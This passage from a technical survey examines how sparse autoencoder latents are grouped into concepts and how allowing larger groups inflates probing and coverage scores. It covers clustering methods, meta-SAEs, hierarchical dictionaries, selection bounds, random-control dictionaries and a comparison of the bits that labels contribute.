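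Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, compare latents directly by the contexts in which they are active, without using explanations. They represent each latent by the tokens on which it is most active, weighted by how active it is, and treat each token as a point given by the model's internal activations there. The distance between two latents is the least total movement needed to turn one weighted set of points into the other. Two latents that never share a token can therefore still be close if the model represents their tokens similarly. They then group the latents by running a standard clustering method on these distances, looking for the division with the smallest average distance within groups.

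They tried this on circuit diagrams, compressing 50 latents into 5 groups and 200 into 20. For each group, a language model read half the members and wrote a caption describing what they share. It then had to pick out a member from a test set that mixed the other half with latents from other groups. On the smaller circuits from Gemma 2 2B, it succeeded 60% of the time for transport groups, 58% for groups formed by a language model, and 52% for groups based on the cosine similarity of decoder directions. On those from GPT-2 small, transport and cosine similarity tied at 69%. On the larger circuits, transport beat the best alternative by about two percentage points for both models.

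These gains are modest, and the test only measures whether a group has a nameable theme. A group could pass while missing half the latents for that theme, which would give it poor recall as a concept detector. Both set-ups also fix the average group size at ten, so a concept with two latents is likely to share its group with unrelated ones. As a partial remedy, Cao and colleagues suggest grouping only latents that are clearly closer to one group's centre than to any other, because they prove that the assignments of such latents are stable.

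### Shared components

Most clustering methods put each latent in exactly one group, but a latent for "Einstein" could reasonably belong to several, which meta-SAEs allow. Leask and colleagues trained one on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 small dictionary. It learned to rebuild each direction from an average of four of its 2,304 units, called meta-latents. If a group consists of all the latents whose directions are rebuilt using a given meta-latent, the average group has about 85 members ($49{,}152 \times 4 / 2{,}304$).

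Such a group can include pieces that never fire together, including absorbed ones. The latent for "rugby" uses a meta-latent for words that start with R. Similarly, latent 1085 could join a group for "starts with S", because its direction contains some of that concept's direction.

But the rugby latent also uses a meta-latent for Ireland, so a union of the Ireland group would fire on every mention of rugby. A component of the decoder direction is part of what the latent adds to the reconstruction, but the latent may fire on many inputs where that component's concept is absent. Some of these groups will therefore have low precision even if their recall is good.

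To check the decompositions, Leask and colleagues gave a language model the explanations of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent out of five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This is good evidence that the components are meaningful, but the meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Leask and colleagues also found that the meta-latents closely resemble the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width. Grouping latents by shared components may therefore be much the same as grouping them by parents in a narrow dictionary, except that a latent can have several parents.

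Levinson uses a meta-SAE for the opposite purpose. He trains it alongside the main SAE and penalises the main SAE whenever the meta-SAE can easily rebuild one of its decoder directions:

$$p_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\|d_i - \hat{d}_i\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $\hat{d}_i$ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of direction $d_i$, and $\sigma$ sets how close it must be to $d_i$ to incur a penalty. On GPT-2 large, the penalty reduced the average size of phi between latents by 7.5%. The average score for how well a latent's explanation predicts its activations rose from 0.230 to 0.248 on a scale from −1 to 1, although only 51.6% of latents scored higher than their counterparts. Reconstruction error rose by 9.3%.

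Levinson aims for purer latents, which can mean more splitting. One latent for the word "too" became two, one for "excessively" and one for "also". This is an improvement if the listed concepts are meanings, but it splits a concept if they are words. If the penalty works as intended, it should also leave fewer shared components for regrouping the split latents.

### The cut-off does the work of k

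Every criterion above has settings that control group size: the similarity cut-off for families, the number of clusters for k-subspace clustering and transport, and the size and sparsity of a meta-SAE. *ConceptViz* (2025), a tool for exploring latents, clusters them at three levels of detail, with 10, 30 and 90 clusters. It uses Ward linkage, which repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the variance within clusters. For a dictionary of 16,384 latents, the average cluster would have about 1,638, 546 or 182 members.

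Loosening a cut-off has the same effect on a union as raising $k$. Suppose it merges latents A and B from the last section's invented example, then adds C, then D. The cluster's F1 goes from 0.80 to 0.87 to 0.84, as it did for groups of two, three and four latents. Anyone who tries all three cut-offs and reports the best has used the labels to choose the group size.

This still leaves much less freedom than choosing the members. Three clusterings with 4,000 clusters each offer at most 12,000 candidates, compared with 730 billion trios. An auditor can also fix the cut-off without labels, as Leask and colleagues did with reconstruction error, and then use the same cut-off for every concept on the list.

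### Dictionaries that come with groups

One can also train a dictionary whose latents already have an order or a grouping, instead of clustering a finished one. A Matryoshka SAE consists of nested dictionaries, each of which has to reconstruct the activation on its own. The smallest might have a few hundred latents. A general latent in it can't easily leave some of its inputs to a specialised latent in a larger dictionary, because the smallest dictionary has to reconstruct those inputs without the specialised latent. General latents therefore tend to survive, and the larger dictionaries add more specific ones. Where this works, a concept needs only one latent, and the specific latents form a ready-made group beneath it. *C²R* notes that the nesting makes reconstruction worse.

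Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, tested six SAE designs on images, using activations from three vision models. For most designs they built the hierarchy after training, treating one latent as the parent of another if the first usually fires when the second does. This criterion can group siblings that never fire together, as long as their parent still exists as a latent.

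Even a standard SAE did reasonably well. On activations from CLIP, about a third of its latents joined the hierarchy, and the children of a parent usually resembled one another. But almost all the hierarchies had only two levels, except in a nested design that limits the number of active latents at several levels at once, instead of nesting dictionaries of different sizes. Grandien and colleagues also found a softer form of absorption, in which a parent still fires but grows weaker as its child grows stronger. Nested designs had less outright absorption but still showed this softer form.

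One design, H-SAE, fixes the hierarchy in advance, here as 361 parents with 16 children each, and training fills these groups with whatever lowers the loss. Parents and children fired together reliably, but the children were rarely more specific than their parents, and many had no clear meaning.

The better hierarchies match human ones only in part. In one, a latent for birds had a branch for chickens, which divided into roosters, hens and eggs, but the bird group also included angels. Another had a latent for "pool" with branches for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards, probably because CLIP was trained on captions that share the word "pool". An auditor who matched "body of water" to that group would count billiard tables as bodies of water. Grandien and colleagues did not ask people how specific each latent is, but measured it by the similarity of the images that activate the latent,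 so their scores are only a rough guide to human hierarchies.

Block-sparse dictionaries make the group the unit of sparsity. Each block has several decoder directions, and the encoder computes a coefficient for each direction. Only the few blocks with the longest coefficient vectors stay active on an input, and an active block's coefficients give a position within its subspace. One block could therefore represent a whole concept manifold, but the design doesn't guarantee that training puts one concept in one block. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (Chang and Krutsylo, 2026) cites an experiment on artificial data in which a single underlying factor still split across blocks.

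Chang and Krutsylo use object labels to prevent this. They use activations from the vision model DINOv3 for small patches of photographs, labelled with 75 kinds of object. Each kind of object gets a block that starts from the main directions in its patches' activations. After a period of ordinary training, they add two objectives. One trains a chosen block to rebuild the difference between the average activation on the object and the average on its surroundings. The other trains a block's strength to predict whether a patch lies on the object.

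Each method had 75 blocks. To test whether the blocks had coherent meanings, they took the six image regions that activated each block most. AI reviewers, who did not know which method had produced each block, judged whether pairs of regions shared a specific meaning, such as an object type or a material, and whether one theme fitted at least five of the six.

| Method | Pairs with a specific shared meaning | Blocks with a theme |
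|---|---|---|
| Block-sparse, no labels | 59.9% | 66.1% |
| Block-sparse, with the object objectives | 67.9% | 70.7% |
| GGF, labels for about half the categories | 79.9% | 82.8% |
| GGF, labels for all categories | 93.4% | 99.4% |

Without labels, about 40% of the pairs had no specific meaning in common, and a third of the blocks had no theme. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the blocks as ready-made groups. With only 75 blocks to cover everything that appears in photographs, some mixing was probably unavoidable, and larger dictionaries may have less of it.

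The guided blocks are much more coherent, but they can't show what a dictionary learns without concepts. If a guided block detects baseball gloves, that is largely because it was trained to. Categories whose labels were not used in training give a fairer test. On these, the best single guided block detected the object in 66.1% of the image crops that contained it, compared with 57.2% for blocks trained without labels, with false alarms on about 5% of the other crops in both cases. The advantage is real but much smaller, and Chang and Krutsylo still used labels to choose the block for each category. With 4,096 blocks, guidance also lowered the share of variance that the dictionary explained from 80.4% to 76.9%.

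### Do the same latents keep firing?

A fixed cluster is most useful if a concept activates roughly the same latents each time. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this in *Beyond a Bag of Features*. They recorded which latents fired on the noun in "This is a shovel", then added up to five adjectives, as in "This is a yellow shovel". Typically, 20% to 60% of the latents that had fired on the noun stopped firing, and more stopped with each added adjective. If latents stood for independent properties, the shovel latents would have kept firing and some latents for yellow would have started firing too.

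Absorption could explain some of this, since a latent for yellow shovels could replace a more general one. But Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce absorption, lost latents at similar rates. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active in an earlier layer. Most of them were also close to their firing threshold on the noun, so they had faded rather than been strongly suppressed. SAEs that allow a fixed number of active latents can't pass this test, because whenever a new latent turns on, another has to turn off.

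Bolik and colleagues also grouped words by how many active latents they share, and compared the groups with human categories such as birds. The groups matched the categories no better than groups based on the model's raw activations. Within a category, a word's overlap with the category's name had almost no relation to human ratings of how typical the word is, so "robin" did not reliably overlap more with "bird" than "penguin" did.

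This instability hurts a cluster less when more of its members fire at once. Suppose an adjective switches off each latent independently 40% of the time. If three members of a cluster fire on "shovel", at least one stays on 94% of the time, and the union still detects the concept. If the concept has split cleanly, only one member fires on any given input, and the union misses the concept 40% of the time unless another member fires instead. The real risk may be somewhat lower, because the latents that switched off tended to have slightly poorer explanations than those that stayed on, and a matched cluster probably contains more latents with clear explanations.

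## How much does a larger allowed group raise the score by itself?

Clustering latents in advance limits a search to a few thousand groups. Most audits have no such limit. They use the labels to pick any $k$ latents, and the score usually rises as $k$ grows.

Part of the rise comes from selection. A larger $k$ gives the search more candidate groups, and the best of many candidates looks better than it really is on the examples used to choose it. The rest is a real gain that persists on new examples, because five latents carry more information than one. But this gain doesn't show that the dictionary isolates the concept. The invented latents for "L or M" and "M" would together identify L on new tokens too, although neither is a latent for L.

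### Counting the candidate groups

In a dictionary of 16,384 ($2^{14}$) latents, each increase of one in group size, up to 16, multiplies the number of possible groups by at least a thousand.

| Group size $k$ | Number of groups | Ceiling on the overstatement with 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about $2^{14}$ | 0.07 |
| 2 | about $2^{27}$ | 0.10 |
| 5 | about $2^{63}$ | 0.15 |
| 16 | about $2^{180}$ | 0.25 |

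The last column limits how far selection can inflate accuracy. To derive it, take $M$ classification rules that someone fixed before looking at the data, such as the union rule applied to each possible group, and test them all on $n$ independent examples. For a single rule, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the measured accuracy $\hat{p}$ exceeds the true accuracy $p$ by $\varepsilon$ or more:

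$$P(\hat{p} - p \ge \varepsilon) \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

The chance that this happens to at least one of the $M$ rules is at most $M$ times as large. Setting $M e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$ equal to a small probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln M + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The table leaves out the confidence term $\ln(1/\delta)$. For groups of five, $\ln M$ is 44 and this term is 3 at $\delta = 0.05$, so including it would raise the ceiling from 0.146 to 0.151. Even without it, $\sqrt{\ln M / 2n}$ is an upper limit on how much the winning rule's measured accuracy overstates its true accuracy on average.

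Group size affects the ceiling more than dictionary width does, because $\ln M$ grows almost in proportion to $k$ but only with the logarithm of the width. Making the dictionary 64 times wider, to about a million latents, raises the ceiling for groups of five from 0.15 to 0.18. The ceiling also depends heavily on the number of examples. With 100 examples, it is 0.47 for groups of five, which rules out almost nothing on a balanced task, where guessing already gets 0.5. The 12,000 clusters from the last section have a ceiling of 0.07, the same as single latents, however many latents each cluster contains.

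Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 useless latents, each of which fires on a random half of 1,024 examples, and half of the examples carry the concept. The latent that best matches the labels will be right on about 56% of the examples. A majority vote of the best five will be right on about 61%, and a vote of the best 16, counting ties as half right, on about 66%. On new examples, all three get 50%, so the search overstates accuracy by 0.06, 0.11 and 0.16, compared with the ceilings of 0.07, 0.15 and 0.25.

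The upper bounds are loose for two reasons. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest chance fluctuations, which occur when a rule's accuracy is near one half. For a rule with a true accuracy of 0.95, the fluctuations are less than half as large. The derivation also adds up the risks for all groups as if the groups were separate, although many share most of their latents, and two groups that differ only in a latent that never fires on the sample make identical predictions on it.

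Fitted weights and cutoffs have the opposite effect, because a k-sparse probe can apply many different rules to the same group. With five latents and 1,024 examples, a linear classifier can divide the examples into "present" and "absent" in up to about $2^{44}$ ways for each of the $2^{63}$ possible groups, so the ceilings in the table hold for unions but not for probes. The ceilings also don't apply exactly to F1, which isn't an average over examples. For a rare concept, F1 depends mostly on the few positives, so selection can inflate it a lot even in a large sample.

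### What held-out examples remove

Selection does not inflate the score when an auditor grades the chosen group on examples that weren't used to choose it, because there is only one rule to test. Even if the auditor tries every group size from one to five on 1,000 test examples and reports the best score, there are only five candidates, and the ceiling on inflation from selection is 0.03.

Some scores don't explicitly separate the examples used to choose a latent from those used to grade it. For each of 61 tasks, Gao and colleagues' *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) fits a one-latent probe to every latent in the dictionary and takes the lowest loss as the score. If the same examples choose the latent and grade it, the score improves with dictionary width because there are more latents to try. The untrained baseline that Klotz and colleagues subtract offsets some of this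 inflation.

A larger group still raises the score when the latents are chosen and tested on separate data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no tasks and trained probes on SAE latents for the language model Gemma 2 9B. They chose the $k$ latents for each probe by mean difference on up to 1,024 training examples and measured AUROC on held-out ones. The average held-out AUROC rose with $k$, while dictionary width made little difference. For the rest of the paper they used $k=16$ for interpretable probes and $k=128$ for performance.

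Kantamneni and colleagues also selected among probing methods. For each task, they kept whichever of several ordinary methods that don't use an SAE did best on validation data. When they added SAE probes to the options, an SAE probe did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, but average performance on the test data went down slightly. If they had chosen by test score instead, adding options could not have lowered that average.

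Adding latents to a group can raise the score on the original kind of data and lower it on other data. Held-out examples usually don't reveal this, because they come from the same source as the training examples. Kantamneni and colleagues trained a probe to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences. They took the eight latents with the largest mean difference, had one language model describe them, and had another rank the descriptions by relevance. A latent for mentions of living rooms ranked first, and one for "objects and materials related to scientific experiments" ranked last. When they tested the probe on sentences in another language, the top latent alone beat all eight by 0.024 in AUROC. On a logical entailment task, it beat all eight by 0.052. On a third task, recognising politicians, they concluded that the probe needed all eight.

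### Benchmark scores from one latent to five

Chanin audited SAEBench in 2026 and ran each of its evaluations five times, with different random seeds, on four public SAEs. Two of the evaluations are versions of k-sparse probing. The original averages over each text, while the newer one uses the 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues and reads only the last token. The table gives their accuracy on held-out examples.

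| SAE | Original, $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=5$ | 113 tasks, $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, width 65,000 | 0.722 | 0.773 | 0.852 | 0.763 | 0.780 | 0.800 |
| Gemma 2 2B, width 16,000 | 0.756 | 0.804 | 0.871 | 0.763 | 0.782 | 0.806 |
| GPT-2 small, width 32,000 | 0.700 | 0.776 | 0.822 | 0.690 | 0.704 | 0.724 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, width 32,000 | 0.782 | 0.825 | 0.869 | 0.742 | 0.758 | 0.785 |

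For the widest dictionary, going from one latent to five adds 0.130 to the score in the original version and 0.037 in the other. For the other three dictionaries, the gains are 0.09 to 0.12 in the original and 0.03 to 0.04 in the other. Changing the seed moved the scores by less than 0.01 in nearly every case, so the difference between the versions isn't noise. It plausibly arises because averaging over a text lets latents for individual words add up. A nurse's biography may mention patients, a ward and a hospital, and a latent for each is active on some biographies where the others aren't. At the last token, far fewer latents are active. But the tasks and the fitting procedure also differ between the versions, and the audit doesn't separate these causes.

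The original version also shows a small effect of width. The wider of the two Gemma dictionaries scores 0.034 lower at $k=1$ and 0.019 lower at $k=5$. The gap would be expected to shrink like this if the wider dictionary had split more concepts, because a larger group can pool the pieces. However, the evidence is thin. Chanin calculates that a difference between two single runs at $k=1$ has to be about 0.035 to be reliable, although the scores here are averages of five runs.

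Larger groups also make methods harder to tell apart. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) compares several existing designs with a new method, BeFOND, on the same 113 tasks. BeFOND works out which latents are active by repeated updates instead of a single pass through an encoder. With 524,288 latents, its accuracy at $k=1$ was 0.789, against 0.774 for the best competitor, a Matryoshka SAE. At $k=5$ the gap to the best competitor was 0.003. With 16,384 latents, BeFOND was first at $k=1$, with 0.771 against 0.768, but second at $k=5$, with 0.812 against 0.814 for BatchTopK, a design that keeps the strongest activations across a batch of inputs. These last two gaps are within the variation between training runs.

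In these experiments, larger groups raised every method's score by a similar amount, between 0.03 and 0.05. BeFOND's advantage mostly disappears when the probe may use five latents, so it probably comes from concentrating a concept in one latent, and hardly at all from keeping more information about the concept in the dictionary. The scores at $k=5$ are therefore of little use for measuring that concentration.

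The choice of $k$ can decide which of several similar dictionaries scores highest. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in a single setting. Their rankings by accuracy at $k=1$ and $k=10$ had a correlation of −0.4, so the two scores tended to disagree about which variant was better. But with only four items, two random rankings have a correlation of −0.4 or lower more than a third of the time. When Chanin retrained the variants from three other random seeds, a different variant ranked first on the original version of the score at $k=1$ for each seed. These results show that neither score can reliably rank such similar dictionaries, and they are weak evidence that small and large groups measure opposite things.

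### Scores where the true features are known

Accuracy can also approach its maximum while the dictionary is still far from correct, as Chanin's 35 SAEs for artificial data show. The data come from *SynthSAEBench* and combine 16,384 known feature directions in 768 dimensions. Each SAE has 4,096 latents, and the set covers five designs at seven values of L0. Since common features are easier to learn, he assumed that each SAE would learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent ones and counted the other 12,288 as outside the dictionary.

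He then created 92 probing tasks, each testing for either a single active feature or a combination of two or three. The combinations imitate concepts like "starts with L" that the model represents as two features, one for capitals and one for lowercase. Each probe had up to 1,024 training examples and up to 3,000 test examples.

At $k=16$, the accuracy on single features inside the dictionary was above 0.99 for almost every SAE. Dictionary quality varied much more. When latents were paired one-to-one with true features, the average cosine similarity between their directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The probes were graded on new examples, so selection can't explain the high accuracy. A probe that can weigh 16 latents against one another can detect a feature that no single latent matches well. An auditor who used this score to measure coverage would conclude that nearly all of the dictionaries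 contain nearly all of these features.

A large $k$ isn't always the worse choice, however. Across the 35 SAEs, the rank correlation between accuracy and the quality of the directions was as follows:

| Concept | $k=1$ | $k=4$ | $k=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature inside the dictionary | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Two or three features inside | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| One feature outside | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
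| Two or three features outside | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.22 |

When a concept is a single feature, the score becomes less informative at $k=16$ because almost every SAE gets nearly everything right. When a concept combines several features, a probe on one latent can't express it even if the dictionary is perfect, so a larger $k$ makes the score a better measure of quality. A single $k$ for every concept will therefore be too large for some and too small for others.

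The lower half of the table is a check on the method. Scores for features that the dictionary doesn't track should not correlate with the dictionary's quality, and on this data the correlations are weak or negative. But the check failed on two altered versions of the data, one where features were active 1.5 times as often and one where their strength varied more. The correlation for single features outside the dictionary at $k=16$ rose to 0.73 and 0.67 respectively. Chanin attributes this to features outside the dictionary becoming detectable through latents for other, correlated features when they are active often enough. Each figure comes from only nine dictionaries, including three that Chanin deliberately damaged and one perfect one, so the exact values are uncertain. Still, this is a case where a group gets credit for a concept because of latents that stand for something else.

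### Dictionaries with frozen parts

In a real language model nobody knows the true features, but a control dictionary can show how much of a score comes without learning them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three kinds of control alongside ordinary SAEs, with the same data and settings:

- In a frozen decoder, the decoder directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
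- In a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move a little, but its cosine similarity with its random starting value has to stay at 0.8 or above.
- In a frozen encoder, the encoder directions stay random, so that training can only adjust the thresholds for firing and the decoder.

They used SAEs with about 74,000 latents on layers 12 and 19 of Gemma 2 2B and about 131,000 latents on layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, and ran SAEBench's original version of sparse probing. At each group size, the table compares the fully trained SAE with the highest-scoring control, for both BatchTopK and JumpReLU, a design that learns a firing threshold for each latent. All the SAEs have an L0 of 160, and each figure is an average over three seeds.

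| Layer and design | Trained, $k=1$ | Best control, $k=1$ | Trained, $k=5$ | Best control, $k=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 12, BatchTopK | 0.721 | 0.692 | 0.849 | 0.797 |
| Gemma 12, JumpReLU | 0.704 | 0.702 | 0.843 | 0.790 |
| Gemma 19, BatchTopK | 0.806 | 0.758 | 0.900 | 0.829 |
| Gemma 19, JumpReLU | 0.813 | 0.736 | 0.900 | 0.858 |
| Llama 16, BatchTopK | 0.766 | 0.752 | 0.874 | 0.848 |
| Llama 16, JumpReLU | 0.798 | 0.768 | 0.882 | 0.842 |

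Going from one latent to five raises the score of the trained dictionaries by 0.107 on average and that of the best controls by 0.093, so most of the gain also occurs in dictionaries whose directions are random or nearly so. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the size of a dictionary can inflate probing scores by itself. They see the results at $k=5$ as evidence against the idea that SAEs learn concepts collectively, in groups of latents, because the trained dictionaries lead by only 3% to 8%.

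The trained dictionaries' lead over the controls is larger at $k=5$ than at $k=1$ in five of the six rows, and the average lead grows from 0.033 to 0.047. This would be expected if trained dictionaries split concepts into pieces and the controls didn't, because pooling the pieces would then help the trained ones more. The effect is small compared with the variation between seeds, which was often 0.02 to 0.04 for a single figure, and the six rows share tasks and models. Still, the controls don't appear to catch up when the group grows to five, even though taking the best of several controls at each size favours them, by the same selection effect that favours the best of many latents.

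The choice of control also matters. Probing reads only the latents' activations, so the decoder directions don't affect the score. Chanin confirmed this by shuffling the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE, which left its accuracy at $k=5$ almost unchanged (0.857 against 0.858). In the frozen-decoder and soft-frozen controls, the encoder learns freely and some latents may well have learned to detect a concept, so a high score for such a control isn't pure chance. The frozen encoder is the closest of the three to a test of chance, since each of its latents responds to a random direction. It trailed the trained SAEs by more than the other two controls did, with an average gap of 0.086 at $k=1$ and 0.100 at $k=5$ (for the version that draws its directions evenly from all possible ones). Chanin found a similar gap for a fully random dictionary with the same L0 as the trained one, which scored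 0.744 at $k=5$, compared with 0.858.

Even so, 0.744 is far above the 0.5 expected from guessing on a balanced task. A random direction in 2,304 dimensions is nearly at right angles to any particular concept's direction, but the best of 74,000 will have a cosine similarity of about 0.09 with it, and a weighted sum of the best five will reach about 0.19. A control dictionary therefore contains some information about the concept, and a larger group of its latents contains more.

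### Coverage as a curve over $k$

Coverage turns these gains in accuracy into a yes-or-no result for each concept. A concept counts as covered if the best group of up to $k$ latents passes a threshold on held-out examples. Suppose, as an invented example, that we test a trained dictionary on 100 concepts as $k$ grows from 1 to 5. The dictionary has 40 of them in a single latent each, splits 10 over two latents and 10 over three, and lacks the other 40. Some groups also pass for concepts the dictionary lacks, by using latents for related things. Suppose this happens for 5% of concepts at $k=1$, and for 10%, 20%, 35% and 50% at $k=2$, 3, 4 and 5. These percentages are also the coverage of a control dictionary that has none of the concepts.

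| Group size $k$ | Trained | Control | Trained minus control | Corrected share | Concepts actually carried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 5% | 38 points | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 55% | 10% | 45 points | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 68% | 20% | 48 points | 60% | 60% |
| 4 | 74% | 35% | 39 points | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 80% | 50% | 30 points | 60% | 60% |

The trained dictionary's coverage nearly doubles, from 43% to 80%. Of the 37-point gain, 20 points come from split concepts and 17 from groups that pass without the concept being there. You can't separate these two gains using the trained dictionary's curve alone. The curve keeps rising after $k=3$, although no concept in the example has more than three pieces.

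Subtracting the control's score at the same $k$ shows this. The difference peaks at $k=3$ and then falls, because beyond that a larger group raises the control's score more than the trained dictionary's. An auditor who compared the trained dictionary at $k=5$ with a control at $k=1$ would get a difference of 75 points, which overstates the trained dictionary's advantage.

Simple subtraction also takes away too much. At $k=3$ the control passes 20% of the concepts, but in the trained dictionary a lucky pass can add to coverage only among the 40 concepts that it doesn't already carry. The column "Corrected share" allows for this. With $c$ for the coverage of the trained dictionary and $c_0$ for that of the control, it is

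$$\frac{c - c_0}{1 - c_0}$$

which is the usual correction for guessing in a multiple-choice test. In the example it recovers the true shares exactly, but only because the lucky passes are spread evenly over the list. Real lists have easy concepts that almost any dictionary passes and that a trained one also carries. If the 20 concepts that the control passes at $k=3$ were all among the 60 that the trained dictionary carries, its coverage would be 60%, and the correction would give 50%. Comparing the two dictionaries concept by concept avoids having to guess, because it shows which concepts only the trained one passes.

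*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* gives measured values for the start of such a curve, $k=1$. With 1,024 latents and 16 active at a time, a trained SAE covered 140 of the 159 classes at an AUROC of at least 0.60. A control with a frozen decoder covered 129, and an untrained random dictionary covered 120. At a threshold of 0.65, the counts were 116, 110 and 88, respectively. Raising the threshold lowered the trained dictionary's coverage from 88% to 73%. Its lead over the untrained dictionary grew from 20 classes to 28, while its lead over the frozen decoder shrank from 11 to 6.

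For single latents ($k=1$), where the search has the fewest candidates, the trained SAE's corrected share at the lower threshold is 51% with the untrained dictionary as the control and 37% with the frozen decoder. At the higher threshold, the shares are 39% and 12%. A dictionary with random parts can therefore achieve much of the coverage even before groups are allowed, and how much to credit to training depends heavily on which parts of the control were random.

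## When does the group become a probe?

If a group may include every latent, the choice of dictionary hardly matters, provided the dictionary reconstructs activations well. A short calculation shows why.

### From reconstruction to probe

Every activation equals its reconstruction plus an error $e$:

$$a = b_{dec} + \sum_i f_i d_i + e$$

A linear probe multiplies the activation by a weight vector $w$, adds a constant $c$, and answers "present" when the result is above zero. Putting the first equation into the probe gives

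$$w \cdot a + c = (c + w \cdot b_{dec}) + \sum_i (w \cdot d_i)\, f_i + w \cdot e$$

The right-hand side is the sum of a constant, a weighted sum of the latents, and the dot product of $w$ with the error. The weight on latent $i$ is $w \cdot d_i$, which measures how far its decoder direction points along the probe's direction. A classifier on all the latents can therefore match any linear probe except for the error term.

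The effect of dropping the error depends on its size along $w$. Suppose a probe scores 2 on every positive example and −2 on every negative one, and the error's contribution to the score is normally distributed around zero. Dropping the error changes almost no answers if that contribution has a standard deviation of 0.5, but about 16% of them if the standard deviation is 2. So a dictionary can have a small error overall and still lose a concept, and concepts that account for little of the activation's variance are most at risk.

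On the SAEBench tasks, a classifier on all of an SAE's latents is about as accurate as one on the raw activations. *AdaptiveK* (Yao, Zhang and Du, 2025) compared the two for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The ratio of the latent classifier's accuracy to the other's was about 0.997 for the paper's own SAE, which activates more latents on more complex texts, and slightly above 1 for a Matryoshka SAE. A ratio above 1 is possible because the encoder is nonlinear, so a linear classifier on the latents can draw boundaries that a linear probe on the activations can't.

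The calculation does not require the decoder directions to mean anything. In one test, Korznikov and colleagues replaced a model's activations with SAE reconstructions. Dictionaries whose directions had to stay close to their random starting values harmed the model's predictions about as little as fully trained ReLU SAEs did. With no limit on $k$, such a dictionary "covers" nearly every concept that a linear probe can detect.

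Random encoders have a similar limit. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, studied concept bottleneck models, which score an input on a list of named concepts and then classify it from those scores alone. They replaced the concepts with $k$ random projections of a $d$-dimensional activation. The best linear classifier on the projections can then imitate any linear probe $w$ with an expected squared error of at most

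$$\lambda_{max}\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)\|w\|_2^2 \quad \text{for } k < d$$

and with no error once $k \ge d$. Here $\lambda_{max}$ is the variance of the activations in their most variable direction. The error vanishes because $d$ random directions span the whole space, so some weighted sum of them equals $w$. A ReLU latent loses the negative half of its reading, but a second latent pointing the opposite way restores it, so $2d$ latents are enough if no threshold removes weak readings.

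For Gemma 2 2B, where $d$ is 2,304, 16 random directions lower this bound by less than 1% and 128 lower it by about 6%. A small group of random latents can't perform like a probe unless its members are chosen using the labels. *VLG-CBM* therefore compares models that use the same number of concepts for a decision. Its model beat its competitors' accuracy by 4% to 51% with five concepts, and by 0.5% to 30% when averaged over a range of numbers. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) limits the leak by splitting a classification into a tree of $m$ decisions, each with its own concepts. It proves that about $m$ times as many random concepts are then needed to keep the classes separable.

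The union rule has no weights to fit, but its score also becomes meaningless without a limit on $k$. Dorrell's optimal dictionary of unlimited width has one latent per data point. A union with no size limit can pick exactly the latents for the positive examples, so it reaches an F1 of 1 for any labels, even random ones. Coverage is therefore evidence about the dictionary only if the auditor restricts the group's size, its weights or the choice of its members.

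### How much the labels supply

The criteria for crediting a group differ in how much they use the labels to choose it. They can be compared by counting the bits needed to record the choices made using the labels. For example, a dictionary might have 16,384 latents and the dataset 1,024 examples, half of them positive. Recording the labels would take 1,024 bits.

| Criterion | What the labels decide | Bits | What the dictionary contributes |
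|---|---|---|---|
| One latent, no fitted cutoff | Which latent | 14 | The rule for when the concept is present |
| Union of five latents | Which five | 63 | Five rules, each of which is enough for "present" |
| Five latents, non-negative weights | Also the weights and the cutoff | 63 to 107 | Five signals that all count in favour of the concept |
| Five latents, free weights | Also which latents count against the concept | Up to 107 | Five signals that jointly hold the information |
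| All latents, free weights | A weight for every latent | Up to 1,024 | Preservation of what the activation already held |

The first four figures are the logarithms of the counts from the last section. These are the number of possible groups and, for fitted weights, the number of ways a linear classifier can divide the examples. The last row has more weights than examples, so the classifier can usually fit any labeling of the training data. Choosing among 4,000 clusters formed in advance takes only 12 bits, fewer than choosing a single latent.

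When a single latent captures a concept, the dictionary alone determines the concept's boundary, so someone who never saw the labels could find that latent on a dashboard and use it. Under the union rule, the dictionary determines the boundary of each piece, but the grouping comes from the labels. The labels add little when the pieces are uppercase and lowercase L, but much more when they are ten fragments with no evident theme.

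Non-negative weights are a compromise that deserves more use. They exclude latents like the invented V, which fires only on words starting with M and got credit for "starts with L" through a negative weight. They still allow an intersection. For example, with a weight of 1 on "L" and on "capital letter" and a cutoff of 1.5, latents that fire at strength 1 pass the cutoff only when both fire. Non-negative weights also block the calculation above, because the copied probe needs a negative weight on every latent whose direction points away from $w$, which is about half the latents in a dictionary with random directions. But fitting the cutoff to the labels can still make it high enough to hide a latent that fires weakly everywhere.

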